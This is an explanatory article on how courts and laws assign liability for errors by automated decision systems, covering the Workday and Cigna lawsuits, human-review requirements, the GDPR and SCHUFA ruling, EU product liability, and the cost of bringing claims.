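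The court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. A reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent one should have known of it but didn't. An insurance manager who cancels an audit because she expects it to find thousands of wrongful refusals is wilfully blind. If she instead reads that most appealed refusals are wrong and never checks the others, she may be reckless. If checking never occurs to her, she is at most negligent.

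Failing to measure errors can therefore protect a deployer against claims that require knowledge, unless the plaintiff can show that the failure was deliberate. It offers less protection under the federal False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The act's definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a vendor in Medicare's WISeR pilot billed for denials while ignoring signs that clinicians hadn't reviewed them, it could be sued under the act even if it had never confirmed the problem.

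In a negligence or insurance case, failing to check can itself be the wrongdoing. The California Supreme Court held in *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979) that an insurer can't refuse payment in good faith without thoroughly investigating the reasons for refusal. Wisconsin's test, from *Anderson v. Continental Insurance* (1978), is harder for a policyholder to meet, because the insurer must have lacked a reasonable basis for the refusal and either known this or recklessly disregarded it. An error that an insurer never checked for is therefore a greater legal risk in California than in Wisconsin.

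Missing evidence can also count against a company. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada didn't say what the discounted fare would have been, so Rivers assumed the answer wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. A tribunal can draw this inference when a company fails to produce evidence it should have. That inference is harder to draw when the company never counted its errors.

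A company that doesn't measure its AI system's errors has little evidence that it was careful. Baker Botts advises companies using AI in California to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, because these support the defences that AB 316 leaves open. A company that expects few errors therefore has a legal reason to measure them, while one that expects many may prefer not to know how many there are.

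### The vendor is responsible

Workday argued that employment discrimination laws didn't apply to it because it only supplied software. Lin disagreed because these laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had alleged that employers let Workday's tools reject applicants, which is a traditional part of hiring. She found nothing in the laws that distinguished between handing this work to software and handing it to a person.

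Under this reasoning, a software vendor's liability depends on how much of the decision its product makes. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to find and reject everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program isn't the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

At a hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the design. Lin reasoned that if the employer didn't know and the vendor couldn't be sued, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

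Her ruling gives applicants another company to sue, but it doesn't excuse employers. She cited the principle that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions, such as hiring. In the Michigan litigation, a judge similarly refused to dismiss claims against vendors that said they had only followed the state's instructions.

Lin was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could support his claims. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join his age claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she ruled that he could also use California law against Workday for applicants in other states, because the company allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers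 only job qualifications, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and reject larger groups that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that employers choose which features to switch on, that their recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

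Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. This weakens the case against its software but doesn't settle it, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful. If 95 of every 100 older applicants failed without the software and 97 failed with it, the two groups would describe almost identical experiences, even though the software had cut an older applicant's chance of success from 5 to 3 percent. Detecting such a difference would require the ages and results of many applicants, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages.

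Deployers and vendors can also divide the cost of lawsuits by contract, for example through an indemnity, which is one company's promise to cover another's losses. Suppose a hotel must refund $1 million to guests wrongly charged for smoking because of a faulty sensor, and the sensor's vendor has promised to cover losses up to $100,000. The hotel still owes the guests the full amount, because the contract only affects what the two companies owe each other. After the vendor pays its share, the hotel bears the remaining $900,000.

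Without the limit, the vendor would pay for everything, and the hotel would have little financial reason to inspect rooms before charging guests. An indemnity can make errors more likely if it protects the company best placed to catch them. A deployer may recover some of its money by blaming the vendor, but doing so usually won't defeat a customer's claim.

### A human made the final decision

A deployer is generally responsible for its employees' mistakes as well as its software's. If an insurer's doctor wrongly refuses a valid claim, the refusal is still the insurer's decision. Proof that a human decided helps a deployer most when it is accused of breaking a law or a promise that required a human decision. A lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna is about such a promise.

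Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna doesn't normally cover. A Cigna doctor then signs off on the refusals. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the consulting firm NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

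At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours in total. The doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully and refused the rest almost instantly. But if a proper review takes at least a minute, they could have given one to no more than 2 percent of the claims, even if they spent no time on the rest.

Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the practice is hard to defend if Cigna promised an individual medical decision. Simple refusals may need little medical judgement, though, such as when a bill pairs a test with a diagnosis that the policy clearly excludes.

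The plaintiffs suing Cigna over automated claim denials allege that its policies assigned decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna owed them benefits, but gave them a chance to add facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he relied on the company's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

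As in the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs suing Cigna might win without showing that any particular refusal was wrong. No court has decided whether Cigna broke its promise. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, names only two plaintiffs and asks to extend a schedule that includes witness interviews and the plaintiffs' request to represent other members.

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has legally required human review at many health insurers. It prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make those decisions after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The state must also be able to inspect the tools.

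SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum review time. A doctor who clicked through a batch of refusals without opening any files would seem to violate it, but one who skimmed each file before agreeing with the software would be harder to challenge. Federal law keeps states from regulating much health coverage, including Medicare Advantage and plans that large employers fund themselves, so the act wouldn't normally apply to UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict.

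Human review can be a real check in one organisation and a formality in another, and how often reviewers override the software is some evidence of which it is. Immigration officers almost never overrode the RCA's recommendations to detain, but physicians at Cohere, the WISeR vendor in Texas, apparently reversed many initial negative results.

A low override rate could mean that human review is a formality or that the software makes few errors, so it has to be compared with the software's error rate. Suppose independent experts find that 13 percent of the claims an insurer's software flags for refusal are flagged wrongly, but its reviewers overturn only 1 percent of the flags. At least 12 of every 100 flagged claims are then wrongly refused. An auditor could also slip clearly valid claims, marked for refusal, into the reviewers' queue and count how many they approve. If they approve almost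 none, the insurer can't credibly say that its reviewers make the decisions.

### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

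The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human who changes nothing. European data-protection authorities have said that this isn't enough, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

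In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the rules by saying the bank had made the decision, while the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

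The ruling therefore limits two defences, because a vendor can't rely on the deployer's formal power to decide if the deployer nearly always follows the score. But the court didn't specify how often a bank must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. The ruling also doesn't establish that the score was wrong. The GDPR gives people ways to challenge a decision, but a properly supervised system can still make errors that favour its deployer.

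The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, can presume the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

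The directive would help in few of the cases described so far, because it covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A hotel guest couldn't use it to recover a false smoking charge. A patient might have a claim if faulty software led to a refusal that injured her, but she would normally have to sue the software's manufacturer. Her insurer would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had built the system or substantially modified it.

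In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which could have included claims against deployers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose only money must therefore rely mostly on each country's own contract and negligence laws.

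### Judging companies whose software has no intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company shouldn't owe its customers less care, and so face less liability, when it replaces staff with software. AI systems have no intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind those systems to objective standards. A court would ask whether the company took reasonable care to reduce the risk of harm, whatever anyone was thinking.

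For an insurer, reasonable care might include sampling refused claims and correcting any errors it finds. It couldn't defend itself by saying that it had never measured its errors. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. If 13 percent of every insurer's denials are wrong, a court that judges care by industry practice may find them all careful enough. An objective standard also doesn't distinguish a company that chose its errors from one that was careless, so courts would still need evidence of human intent to justify heavier penalties for the first.

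In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes instead that the law treat an algorithm like a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as it would be for harm an employee causes. This rule is well suited to errors that profit the company, because the company's gain helps establish its responsibility.

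One objection to attributing an algorithm's conduct to a company is that fraud requires a state of mind, and an algorithm, unlike an employee, can't know or intend anything. Diamantis offered an answer in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), arguing that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. An insurer whose database recorded thousands of successful appeals could then count as knowing about them, even if no manager had looked.

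But this could also hold a company responsible for "intending" a programming mistake that nobody noticed. If a court treated every such mistake as intended, it would no longer distinguish errors a company chose from errors it never examined. The control requirement could also be a problem, since a small hotel may have little control over the software in a sensor it rents.

### When a case costs too much to bring

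Even if courts would reject all these arguments, a deployer can still keep most of the money. Suppose it wrongly takes $500 from each of 10,000 customers, and proving this costs $600,000 in legal and expert fees. The customers could spend that sum together to recover $5 million, but none of them would spend it alone to recover $500. If 1 percent go to a small-claims court instead and all of them win, the deployer repays $50,000 and keeps $4.95 million.

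Moffatt could bring a case without a lawyer or an expert because the evidence was simple and included a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A patient can't document a threshold this way, and may not know that software had any part in the refusal. The lawsuit against Cigna followed ProPublica's report, which relied on internal documents.

Rulings on whether people can sue together, such as those in the car valuation cases, can therefore matter more to a deployer than rulings on who made the decision. If Lin grants Workday's request, the 15,000 people who joined Mobley's age claim would have to sue individually. Some discrimination laws let a winning plaintiff recover legal fees, which makes individual suits more realistic. But Mobley's case has lasted almost four years without a ruling on whether the software discriminated.

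Workday would have a legitimate objection to a group lawsuit if its tools never scored most of the people who joined, because a single judgment could then make it pay for rejections it had nothing to do with. But applicants usually can't tell whether software scored them, and Workday and the employers have the records that would show it. If a court required applicants to prove they were scored before it ordered the companies to search those records, it would reject valid claims along with invalid ones.

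When each victim has lost too little to hire a lawyer, a public authority can sometimes sue instead, without first assembling a group of victims. In its suit against Meta, for example, Rhode Island demands the company's profits from scam ads. Such a suit can make errors expensive for the company that profits from them.
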